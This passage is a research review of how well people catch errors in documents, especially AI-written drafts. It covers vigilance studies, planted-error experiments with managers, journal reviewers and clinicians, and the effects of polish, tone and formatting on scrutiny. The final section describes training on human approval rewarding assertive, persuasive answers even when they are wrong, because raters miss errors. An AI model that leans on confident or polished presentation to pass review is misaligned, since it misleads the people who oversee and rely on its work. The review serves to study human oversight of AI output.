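During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines on their radar screens as the hours passed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his clock test, people watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps for up to two hours and reported the occasional double step. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, detection fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly. People given a half-hour break after the first half hour recovered fully.

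Many later experiments found the same *vigilance decline*. In most of them, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15. Reading through the battery report or checking its sources would each take long enough for the decline to set in.

Studies of complicated tasks conflict on whether performance declines over time. Jerison had people watch three displays at once, and they got worse from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources of signals over several hours and found little or no decline, although people missed many signals throughout. When later researchers made tasks more mentally demanding, a little extra demand helped, but too much brought the decline back. Fisk and Schneider found a decline only in tasks that needed deliberate effort, while performance held steady on skills that people had practised until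 they were automatic.

Researchers also disagree about what declines. Much of the loss looks like a shift in the criterion, with people becoming less willing to report a target, as happens when targets are rare, because false alarms usually fall along with detections. According to the National Academies chapter, sensitivity itself falls only in very demanding situations, such as those with faint signals, a fast stream of events or a load on memory. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) questioned the evidence for even those losses, arguing that people in these experiments raise so few false alarms that the usual measures of sensitivity are not free of bias. Fraulini et al. (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, replied that this argument overlooks important parts of existing theory.

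Reading a report differs from the clock test in mostly encouraging ways. The text stays on the page, and every paragraph is new. Readers also set their own pace, which should help, since people watching for signals do worse when events arrive quickly. But to find a contradiction, a reader on page 7 has to remember what was on page 3, and that kind of memory load does seem to tire people.

### Spreadsheets and manuscripts

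Raymond Panko, who studies spreadsheet errors, ran an experiment much closer to ordinary office review. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), 60 undergraduates inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%.

Groups clearly did better than individuals, but they found fewer errors than three people working independently should. If each person has a 37% chance of missing any given error, all three would miss it about 5% of the time, so together they would catch about 95% of errors. The shortfall suggests that some errors are hard for almost everyone to find, or that group members talked each other out of correct findings. A second reviewer therefore adds less than multiplying the miss rates would suggest, particularly when both reviewers have the same training.

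The 63% detection rate is probably higher than reviewers of AI work would achieve. A spreadsheet's formulas are visible, so an inspector can find many errors without leaving the file. The participants also knew they were looking for errors. But they were students, and an accountant who knew the business might notice errors they missed.

Experts reading prose have done considerably worse. Schroter, Black and colleagues sent reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, 2008). The 522 reviewers who returned the first paper reported an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors, or 29%. The averages for the second and third papers were 2.7 and 3.0. In an earlier trial by Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), reviewers commented on about two of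 eight planted weaknesses.

These numbers may understate what the reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the other eight. But that cannot explain why reviewers who did not recommend rejection left errors out. The most commonly reported error was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which undermines a trial's result. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

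These trials are the closest older evidence to the review of an AI-written report. Qualified people reviewed fluent, professional prose, mostly without access to the underlying data, and many of the errors were in the reasoning rather than the typing. However, journal reviewers have more reason to be critical because they expect to reject many papers, while a manager who has asked for a report generally hopes to use it.

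Training has not helped much. Schroter and colleagues gave some of their reviewers a workshop or a self-teaching package after the first paper, but this only slightly affected how many errors they reported. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review of biomedical journals* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) pooled trials of reviewer training and estimated a gain of 0.20 standard deviations, too small to distinguish reliably from no effect. Even if real, a gain of that size would move an average reviewer only to about the 58th percentile of untrained reviewers. The estimate is also based on ratings of the written reviews, not on the share of errors reviewers detected.

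### Rarity and fatigue in AI-written documents

Panko's and Schroter's teams each put many errors into a single document. If the low-prevalence effect carries over to reading, people would find a smaller share of the errors in a stack of mostly clean reports than they did in these experiments. Nobody appears to have tested this with AI-written documents, or measured how reviewers' detection rates change over a long session of reading them. The closest evidence is the fading attention that Huang and colleagues noticed in their pilot round.

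The likely obstacle is the amount of reading required, which Evans and colleagues also faced. If one report in a hundred is faulty, a study that needs 50 faulty reports must include about 5,000 reports, which would take more than 1,600 hours to read at 20 minutes each. Evans and colleagues avoided this by hiding their test cases in work that people were already doing, and an organisation that already reviews AI drafts in large numbers could do the same.

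Some people already have that much to review. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, set groups of agents to work on open-ended research and estimate that reviewing all the output would take months. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked, some of which a computer had also verified line by line. Unless errors are planted in the rest, a similar result from human readers could mean either that the work is clean or that the readers missed errors.

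## Experiments with errors planted in AI drafts

A few newer studies are closer to the review of AI-written documents than the mammogram and spreadsheet studies, because they observe professionals working with drafts they believe an AI produced. In the most detailed, *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), managers found about 41% of the planted errors. By comparison, journal reviewers in the older trials reported 29% of major errors, and students working alone found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet. On average, the managers found the same share whether they thought an AI or a person had written the drafts.

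### How the managers' experiment worked

Emma Wiles, of Boston University, ran the experiment with three researchers from the BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of Boston Consulting Group. They recruited managers through an expert network, a company that finds professionals for paid research. All the managers worked in human resources or finance at private companies and reviewed relevant documents at least once every three months. Two-thirds were directors, vice presidents or executives.

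1,261 people took an opening survey, and 857 of them returned for the experiment about a week later. The researchers dropped 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813. Another 100 submitted no reviewed documents, so the detection rates come from 713 people.

Each manager had 20 minutes to review as many of five documents as possible. Anyone who reviewed all five had an average of four minutes for each, enough to read it through but hardly enough to check its sources. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets, marking errors with highlights, flags and comments.

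Managers in the same field all received the same five documents, but the researchers randomly assigned each manager one of three stories about where the drafts came from. In the first, the manager had produced them with an AI tool. In the second, the author was ALEX-3, an "AI employee" that had reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart. In the third, the author was Alex, a human employee in the same position.

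| Share of planted errors found | "AI tool" | "AI employee" | "Human employee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All managers | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Firms without AI agents on the organisation chart | 42% | 44% | 41% |
| Firms with AI agents on the chart | 37% | 30% | 42% |

The first column shows the averages Wiles and colleagues report, and the other two add their estimated effects to those averages. Across all managers, the difference between the "AI tool" and "AI employee" stories was less than half a percentage point, give or take about four points, so a large average effect is unlikely.

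The equal scores are some evidence against a simple form of automation bias. If managers trusted machines more than people, those who thought a person had written the drafts should have found more errors. However, only about three-quarters of the managers in the tool and human groups could say afterwards who had supposedly written the drafts, compared with almost nine in ten in the AI-employee group. Any effect of the supposed author on the scores would therefore be weaker than if every manager had noticed and remembered it.

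About 30% of the passages that managers flagged were not errors. The managers missed more than half of the errors and rated their confidence in signing off the documents at about 3.5 out of 5.

The paper does not report how many errors each document contained, how many a typical manager found per document, or how many documents people finished. A manager who checked two documents carefully could therefore have a similar score to one who skimmed all five, even though they would review quite differently at work.

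### The subgroup behind the headlines

The experiment became known for a different result. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a short summary of a *Harvard Business Review* article by members of the team, reports that managers "identified 18% fewer errors" when the researchers presented the AI as an employee. The summary mentions a study of more than 1,200 managers but not that the drop occurred only in a subgroup. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, correctly describes the overall differences as statistically insignificant.

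The subgroup is managers whose companies already list AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. In the opening survey, 23% of people said their company did this. At these firms, managers found 37% of the errors when they thought the drafts came from a tool and about 30% when they thought an AI employee had written them. At other firms, believing that an AI employee had written the drafts made no significant difference.

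The working paper describes this drop as 16%, but that figure isn't the fall in the detection rate. It refers to the *F1 score*, which also penalises false alarms:

F1 = 2 × errors found / (2 × errors found + false alarms + errors missed)

A reviewer who finds every error and flags nothing else has an F1 score of 1. The reviewer of the battery report, who caught six of ten errors and raised three false alarms, would score 12/19, or 0.63. In the subgroup, the average F1 score was 0.44 with the tool story and about 0.07 lower with the AI-employee story, which gives the 16% figure. The detection rate fell by 7.1 points from 37%, a relative drop of about 19%, so the magazine's 18% is closer to what most readers would take "fewer errors found" to mean.

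Wiles and colleagues suggest that the label matters only where it is believable. Managers may regard "AI employee" as marketing talk if their company has never given software a job title, but if it has put an agent on the org chart, they may react as they would to a subordinate's work and feel that somebody else is responsible for the mistakes. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles uses a spreadsheet as an analogy. People who make a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might eventually become convinced that Steve had made the mistake.

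The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from a small subgroup. The paper does not give the subgroup's size, but if it included 23% of the 713 scored managers, it had about 164 people, or roughly 55 for each story. The label's effect on detection was 8.6 points worse at firms with AI agents on the chart than at firms without, and the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about 1 to 16 points, so the true gap could be large or very small.

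It also matters whether the researchers planned to look at this subgroup, because a team that tries enough subgroups will eventually find an effect in one by chance. They registered the trial on 6 January 2026, three days before the managers began their reviews. (The paper dates the experiment to January 2025, but the ethics approval came in December 2025, so the year is almost certainly a slip.) The public part of the registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the outcomes, a target of about 790 usable participants and three traits for balancing the groups: field, frequency of reviewing and daily AI use. It does not mention organisation charts. The full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the team chose the subgroup before or after seeing the results.

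The researchers asked about organisation charts before the experiment, so the stories could not have influenced the answers. They also checked whether daily AI use, working in the technology industry or working at a large company produced the same pattern, and none of them did. But testing more ways of dividing the sample raises the chance of a false positive. If a team tests four independent divisions and none of them really matters, there is a 19% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test.

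Random assignment also determined only which story managers in the subgroup read, not which companies put AI agents on their charts. Those companies tend to be larger, and their managers in the survey were less senior. Something else about these companies could make people respond to the label. The evidence does not suggest that their managers generally check AI work more closely, although 66% said that they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% of other managers. With the tool story, they found slightly fewer errors than the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

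The stories differed in more than the job title. In the tool version, the manager had personally used software that was new to them. In the AI-employee version, a team member with six months of service had done the drafting. Some managers may have checked less because they assumed a colleague with six months in the job was competent. An AI tool with a six-month record would have made a cleaner comparison.

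### Passing the draft to someone else

After the review, the researchers asked the managers whether they wanted another person to check the documents. About 98% said yes when nothing was at stake. The researchers then asked again with lottery-style tickets at stake. Managers who asked for help would gain three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lose three if they had caught more than half. Those who declined would keep what they had.

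The average detection rate was 41%, so asking would have benefited many of the managers, probably most. Only 46% of those with the tool story asked, which suggests that many managers overestimated how well they reviewed.

In the subgroup, 50% of those who thought the drafts came from a tool asked, compared with about 72% of those who thought the author was an AI employee. This is the 44% relative rise given in the published accounts, and the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for the fall in detection. The label's effect differed by 25 points between the two kinds of firm (95% interval about 8 to 42).

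Wiles told HCAMag that the managers were "kicking it down the road" because they already regarded the work as somebody else's job. That may be right, but passing the drafts on was also often sensible in the experiment. Managers in the subgroup made the better-paying choice about 17 percentage points more often when the AI was described as an employee than when it was described as a tool. Those given the employee description had caught fewer errors, so more of them needed the help.

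A second check could make up for the weaker first one. Suppose each second reviewer finds 37% of the errors, independently of the first. With the tool story, where half the drafts get a second review, the two rounds together would catch about 49% of the errors. With the AI-employee story, the first round catches only 30%, but 72% of the drafts go to a second reviewer, so the total is also about 49%. This would take 22 extra reviews per hundred managers. In practice, second reviewers tend to miss some of the same errors as the first, as the spreadsheet groups did, so the extra reviews would probably catch fewer errors than this.

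The managers also divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, their company's leadership and the AI system. In the subgroup, managers given the tool story assigned themselves 51 points and the AI 19. Those given the AI-employee story assigned themselves about 9 fewer and the AI about 8 more. This evidence is weaker because the data are just barely consistent with no difference between the two kinds of firm. The points that moved to ALEX-3 went to a system that bears no consequences, since it cannot lose a bonus or answer a lawsuit. Wiles and colleagues recommend that companies name a human owner for each agent and set minimum standards for review.

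### Clinical notes and replies to patients

Clinicians already review AI drafts as part of their job, commonly when replying to messages that patients send through a hospital's website. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, all published between 2023 and 2025. In live pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of them before sending.

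So much editing suggests that clinicians do read the drafts. But many studies measure edits by the number of characters changed or the length of the message. These measures would count a softened greeting and a cut paragraph as edits even if the doctor left a wrong dose in place, and would barely register an important one-digit correction to a dose. These studies therefore can't be used to estimate how often clinicians catch errors.

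The most encouraging figures for human review come from dictation. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies of AI documentation in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If these are shares of notes containing such an error, as seems most likely, review removed these errors from almost nine in ten of the affected notes, a far better result than any the managers achieved.

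One reason may be who did the reviewing. Professional transcriptionists often review dictated notes before the clinician signs them. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) covers documents of this kind. Where a transcriptionist is involved, part of the improvement comes from a trained specialist whose whole job is finding such errors, and a busy clinician working alone might not achieve the same improvement.

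Dictation errors are also easier to catch. O'Kane and colleagues describe a system that transcribed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day as at least ten minutes. The clinician had just said the correct version aloud, and ten minutes makes no sense to anyone who prescribes facemasks. A dictated note also keeps the speaker's wording and order, so a wrong word tends to stand out.

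An AI scribe, by contrast, selects what to include in the note from the whole consultation. Its errors are mainly omissions. O'Kane and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 1.47% of note sentences and an omission rate of 3.45% of transcript sentences. If left uncorrected, 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

Suppose the conversation at one appointment runs to 150 sentences and the draft note to 40. The draft would contain about 0.6 hallucinated sentences and leave out about five sentences from the conversation that mattered. About 0.3 hallucinations and 0.9 omissions per note would be serious, so a clinician who corrected every hallucinated sentence would still leave about three-quarters of the serious errors in place.

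Clinicians were at the appointment, so unlike the manager with the battery report, they may remember what is missing. But O'Kane and colleagues conclude that omissions may still be particularly hard to spot. Clinicians will also remember an appointment less well at the end of a day with 25 patients than straight after it. In simulations, they took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, while in one comparison the scribes produced a first draft for a 15-minute appointment in about a minute.

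Clinicians' own notes are a poor standard for comparison, though. In one study that O'Kane and colleagues cite, nurses recorded only half of the patient problems they had discussed aloud. In direct comparisons, AI notes were less likely than clinicians' own to omit information but more likely to include unnecessary or invented details. An AI scribe might therefore improve the record even if its users are mediocre reviewers.

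How well clinicians find errors in AI drafts remains largely unknown. *From authoring to editing*, a framework for teaching trainee doctors to use AI scribes, points out that relying on clinician review assumes both that clinicians can find the errors and that they actually do the review. It concludes that published evidence addresses neither assumption, because studies of AI scribes in use have focused on time saved and how burdened clinicians feel.

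### Consultants using a model that was wrong

Researchers can also study how people handle AI errors without planting any, by choosing a task that the model does badly. Dell'Acqua and colleagues did this in a 2023 consulting experiment with GPT-4, and the journal version of their paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, appeared in 2026. Lijo's calculation of over-trust uses the times and accuracy figures from this experiment.

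The 758 participants were BCG consultants, about 7% of the firm's consultants at their level. Roughly half did product-development tasks that suited GPT-4. The other 373 had to write a persuasive answer to a business problem, using figures and interviews with customers and company staff. Experienced BCG staff designed the problem to be realistic.

| | Correct answers | Average time | Rated coherence of the answer |
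|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 37.7 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 30.9 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 with an introduction to prompting | 60% | 26.2 minutes | 7.3 |

According to the paper's abstract, consultants with AI were 19% less likely to be correct. This is a difference in percentage points, since 84% of consultants without AI were correct, compared with an average of about 65% across the two GPT-4 groups.

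On this task, consultants who received the introduction to prompting were right 11 percentage points less often than those who had only the tool, although with about 120 people in each group, a gap of that size could be chance. The introduction may have made people more confident in the tool, or better at getting a full answer from it that they could paste in.

The group with the most wrong answers also wrote the answers rated most coherent. A partner who received these recommendations without knowing the correct answer would have had little reason to suspect that group's work.

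These percentages don't measure how often consultants detected the model's mistake. Some may have noticed and corrected it, but others may have barely used the model, and 16% of those without AI also got the answer wrong. More than half of the consultants given the misleading tool still reached the right answer, but they were working in their own field on a problem with one main question. A ten-page report can be wrong in dozens of places, and the reviewer isn't told which ones matter.

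On the tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants with access to it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. But the model can do one task well and another badly even when both look equally hard to a professional, an uneven pattern that Dell'Acqua and colleagues call a "jagged technological frontier". Relying on the model was a good policy for half of the participants and a bad one for the rest, and they could not tell from their task which group they were in.

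Current models are far more capable than GPT-4 was and can easily do many tasks that AI could not do reliably in 2023, so the 60% figure doesn't show how often consultants would be wrong today. But as failures become rarer, consultants have fewer chances to learn where models still fail.

### From planted errors to ordinary drafts

An office reviewer would probably find a smaller share of errors than the managers did. One reason is that the managers' documents all contained errors, while many ordinary drafts contain none that matter. Rare errors may be easier to miss, as rare cancers were for the radiologists.

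The second reason is that the managers knew they were in a study of reviewing, and they had already checked a short document for errors in the opening survey. In the office, finding a mistake means extra work for them.

Other features of the experiment probably made the managers look worse at reviewing than they are. They were reviewing budgets and job descriptions for an imaginary company. A finance director reading her own department's budget knows roughly what it spends on travel, and would notice a figure ten times too large without opening a source. She could also take longer than four minutes, or ask the person who supplied the numbers. On the other hand, nobody could lose their job over a mistake in the experiment.

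The age of the model affects the studies differently. Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured people working with a particular system, so their accuracy figures reflect that system as it was in 2023. Wiles and colleagues fixed the text in advance, so their detection rates depend on what the managers expected from AI in January 2026, not on how good any model was at the time. Those expectations may change as people get used to drafts that are nearly always right.

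## Whether polish and formatting lower scrutiny

In Wiles and colleagues' experiment, managers in the same field all reviewed the same documents, so the results cannot show whether they would have checked rougher drafts more carefully. AI drafts usually have *polish*, meaning fluent prose, a clean layout and a finished look, whether or not the content is right. People who receive AI-written work complain about polished documents with little content. Wrong answers can also read well, as the consultants' did in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' study.

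Neither fact shows that polish makes people check less. The best test would put the same error into a polished document and a plain one and count how many reviewers find it in each. Few experiments have done anything close to this, and in some of them better formatting made errors easier to find.

### Why a finished look might mislead

Before language models, a well-written report with clean charts took days of work, and a person who took that trouble had probably checked the numbers too. Economists call such a feature a *costly signal*, which is informative because people with poor work find it harder to produce. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond "Made with AI"* that generative AI has broken this signal by making fluent prose almost effortless for everyone.

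Suppose 90% of sound reports used to be polished, compared with 30% of faulty ones. Polish would then have tripled the odds that a report was sound. Once an agent polishes every draft, polish no longer indicates whether a draft is sound, but a reviewer may still treat it as evidence out of habit. If 20% of the drafts are faulty, that reviewer will estimate that only about 8% are. With the costs in Lijo's illustration, the reviewer will check each draft for 11 minutes instead of 16 and miss errors in 2.2% of drafts instead of 0.85%.

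Reviewers who keep finding errors in polished reports should learn not to trust polish, but the effect of *processing fluency* might be harder to unlearn. Processing fluency is the ease with which someone takes in information, and people tend to treat ease as a sign of truth. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino reported in 1977 that people found statements more believable if they had seen them before. Reber and Schwarz reported in 1999 that people more often judged a statement true when its colour stood out clearly from the background. Zhang and colleagues cite both papers as reasons to think that smooth text makes readers less vigilant. They also note that ease can be a useful guide to truth in settings where the two are correlated.

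But those experiments asked people to judge single statements that they had no means of checking. A reviewer can find a sentence plausible and still open the source. To learn whether polish reduces checking as well as raising belief, researchers need to watch people who are able to check.

### Finished outputs in Anthropic's logs

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. The company used an automated tool to record whether each conversation contained any of 11 behaviours, such as checking a fact or asking Claude to explain its reasoning. Users behaved differently in the 1,209 conversations where Claude produced an *artifact*, such as a document, an app or a piece of code.

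| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Provided examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several rounds | +9.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |

Users gave more direction and did less visible checking. Gaps of this size in samples this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but they have several other possible explanations, and polish is only one of those Anthropic suggests.

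The tasks may differ, since someone designing a web page cares how it looks and whether it works, and may have few facts to check. Users may also check their artifacts outside the chat, which the logs don't record, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. The extra direction could explain part of the largest drop, because a user who supplies the goal, the format and some examples at the start leaves less context for Claude to miss.

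Across the whole sample, users who refined the work over several rounds were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to identify missing context. Artifact conversations had more of this refinement, so we would expect more questioning in them, but there was less. If Anthropic had compared only conversations with similar amounts of refinement, the gaps between artifact conversations and others might well have been wider.

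Even so, we cannot conclude from the logs that polish caused the drop, because users were not randomly assigned to receive an artifact or a plain answer. Anthropic describes the findings as correlational. The study also did not measure polish. It counted both clumsy scripts and well-designed slide decks as artifacts, without comparing rough outputs with polished ones. And because the sample excluded conversations with a single exchange, it left out people who took the first draft and left. Those users did no checking in the chat, and polish may matter most for them.

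### Experiments with tone, length and readability

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave chatbots of the time hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and in either simple or complex language. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer. Because a change of tone might also change how many errors a model made, the researchers checked 300 of the answers for each type of error themselves, as a standard for comparison.

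The crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap grew when the answer sounded assertive and shrank when it sounded cautious. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. A confident tone therefore seems to have misled the crowdworkers. Complex language had no significant effect on how many factual errors they reported.

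This is fairly good evidence that tone matters, but it has limits. The researchers who set the standard knew what they were testing. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong, so the experiment did not compare the same content in two tones. The readers were crowdworkers judging short chatbot answers, and they had less at stake than a manager who will act on a report.

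Zhang and colleagues tested whether people can tell true from false when all the text is fluent. They wrote six short academic summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some were accurate, and others contained fluent inventions, such as a silk-producing "Hua Dynasty". Each of 81 non-experts rated three summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). One summary had no label, one had a banner labelling it as AI-written, and one had a sidebar showing how many of its claims had support, which the researchers call *provenance density*.

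| What accompanied the text | Average rating of fabricated text | Average rating of accurate text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Sidebar counting verified claims | 3.9 | 8.1 |

Without a label, people rated the invented summaries slightly higher than the true ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance. One participant said the summaries "sound believable and well written". This result fits the idea that people judge by style when they have nothing else to go on. But the experiment included no badly written summaries, so it cannot show that polish made anyone more credulous. People who know nothing about the history of silk might have judged badly written summaries just as poorly.

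Topic may also have affected the results. The accurate text without a label was always about quantum computing, while the fabricated ones were about silk and matcha. If people found quantum computing harder to believe, the results would understate their ability to tell true from false. The fabricated text with the sidebar was always about matcha, so the large gap in the bottom row may be partly due to topic. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the design was incomplete and call for a version that tests every combination.

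The sidebar was also always right, because the researchers set it by hand. When they built a working version and ran it on 200 AI answers, its score ranked a correct answer above a false one only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A sidebar that wrongly showed "5/5 claims verified" would also make an answer look more polished, and would probably be more dangerous than smooth prose.

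Length is another part of presentation. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems, each with an AI's analysis and conclusion, and asked them whether the AI was right. In seven of the problems, the researchers kept the analysis but replaced the conclusion with a wrong one, so readers could catch the error by following the steps, without consulting anything else.

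| Length of the AI's answer | Judged a wrong answer correctly | Judged a right answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 72% |
| Medium | 54% | 81% |
| Long | 31% | 80% |

When the AI's answer was wrong and either short or long, people scored below the 50% that guessing would have produced, so they were following the AI's conclusion even where it clashed with the analysis above it. The advantage of medium length is much less certain, because seven wrong answers spread over three lengths leave only two or three problems for each, and the medium ones may have been easier. The longest answer had 150 words, so all of them were short compared with a report.

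In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), people edited abstracts less if they found them more readable, whether a person or GPT-4o had written them. The 297 participants, who had computer science backgrounds, edited the abstracts for an imaginary conference, with a bonus if reviewers accepted the result. Some received the published abstract of a real paper and others a version by GPT-4o. When nobody told them the source, participants changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI versions, which they also rated as more readable.

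The lighter editing of the AI abstracts looks like an effect of polish, but it may have been the right decision, since an abstract that reads well needs less rewriting. The study contained no planted errors, and reviewers accepted the edited AI abstracts about as often as the edited human ones (71% against 73%). People with doctorates edited the AI abstracts more than the human ones. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced writers recognise the quirks of AI prose where others see only good writing. Telling people that AI had written an abstract did not make them edit it more. They changed 211 characters on average when told and 245 when not told, a difference that could be due to chance.

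*Eclipsing Expertise* (Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury, 2026) describes an experiment that would answer the question more directly. Experts would receive the same AI analysis, with the same logical error, in either eloquent or plain language. The abstract gives the design and expected contributions but no results.

### When formatting makes errors easier to find

Plain presentation does not guarantee careful review either. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals to review AI analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a fictional television company. The AI wrote and ran code for eight tasks, and the participants read an explanation of its methods and results in ordinary paragraphs.

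A highlighted note on each task warned the ten participants that the AI often made mistakes. The researchers had them restate the AI's method in their own words, then asked them to list the shortcomings, and offered the three best performers $6 on top of the basic $8. Even so, the participants found no flaw consistently, and all ten missed some of the flaws serious enough to cause a bad business decision.

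Spotting many of these flaws required no statistics. When asked to find the drivers that would maximise sales, the AI considered only values the company had already tried, so it could never recommend, for example, spending more on advertising than before, and nobody objected. When asked to explain sudden peaks in sales, it ignored holidays, and most of these marketing professionals did not notice. They were better at spotting a wrong step than a missing one. No participant named any of the variables the AI should have added to its sales model, which fits the general difficulty of finding omissions.

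Virk and Liu suspected that readers overlook an AI's decisions when they are buried in paragraphs. In a second survey, they showed 18 new participants the method broken into separate steps. For half of the tasks, each step also came with two alternatives the AI could have chosen.

The clearest improvement came on a pricing question. The AI was supposed to find how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000.

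| How the method appeared | People who noticed that the AI tested one price |
|---|---|
| In paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
| In separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| In separate steps, with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

If the result holds up, a clean, structured layout made people more likely to find this error. With so few people, a gap as large as the one between the first two rows would arise by chance about one time in seven. This error was also the only flaw for which the steps alone made a substantial difference, and Virk and Liu call it relatively obvious.

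The alternatives had mixed effects. On three tasks, including the pricing one, people who saw them found fewer flaws than people who saw only the steps, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and took up attention. On four other tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws by a wide margin, though those flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Virk and Liu think that seeing the alternatives may have prompted people to think harder in general, and they treat this as early evidence.

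Several participants wanted a more visual presentation. A chief marketing officer objected that the AI had offered no data or illustration and "we're just supposed to trust the results". The objection was fair, since the AI reported that its best sales model had a mean squared error of about 134 million, which most managers can't interpret. The square root, about 11,600, is roughly how far a typical forecast missed, and managers could compare that with ordinary weekly sales. A chart of forecasts beside actual sales would let them make the comparison at a glance.

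Charts and steps like these help because they give the reviewer something to check. If the battery report printed "14,000 this year, 7,000 last year, up 100%" with a link beside each number, a reviewer could redo the division and look up the two counts. A shaded box with the growth figure and an upward arrow also looks tidy, but it would allow neither check. Like most cover pages and icons, it just makes the page look finished, which gives reviewers no reason to check less carefully.

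Structure can look like exposed reasoning without helping anyone find an error. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting an AI's reasoning on problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and logic. One format listed the steps in order, while more elaborate ones began with a plan or divided the problem into smaller ones. The researchers planted one error in each of 42 solutions and asked 50 people to find the errors.

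People preferred the formats with plans and subproblems, but they were better at finding errors in the simple list of steps. With the formats they preferred, they more often reported errors in correct solutions, and they tended to trust the solutions highly and be reluctant to verify them. A plan at the top of a solution may reassure readers that the AI was methodical while giving them more to read before they reach the faulty step.

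The problems took only about four steps, so readers had little need for a plan, though they might need one for a ten-page report. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the researchers planted errors in the general-knowledge problems for only two of the six formats, one of which divides the problem. If those errors were harder to find, the totals would make that format look worse than it is. Even so, asking reviewers which layout they like is clearly a poor way to choose one.

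Placing evidence beside each claim is the most direct way to show what supports a document, but it may not change what people do. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an AI to answer questions about research papers, with and without an interface that matched claims to evidence. They trusted the AI less with the interface, a small-to-medium effect, but did not rely on its answers significantly less. Several participants edited very little because they were short of time, so the linked evidence may have made them aware of problems they had no time to address.

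These experiments all used running text or lists, so they provide little evidence about slides and charts. Friedman and colleagues say that comparatively little research has compared even paragraphs with bullet points, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the column width and line breaks the same for everyone. A slide deck could plausibly be worse than a report, because a slide has little room for sources or qualifications. A chart could help reviewers by revealing an absurd value that a paragraph would hide, but it could also mislead them by making an invented number look like a measurement.

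### Models trained on human approval

Polish could also mislead reviewers because developers train language models partly on people's approval. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict those ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that score highly. If raters miss errors in persuasive text, this process rewards the model for being persuasive, even when it is wrong.

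An assertive tone does seem to make raters less critical. In Hosking and colleagues' data, factual errors lowered an answer's overall score much less than a refusal to answer did, and ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. That correlation does not prove that raters reward tone, because better answers may also sound more assertive. But Llama 2, which was trained heavily for human approval, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality.

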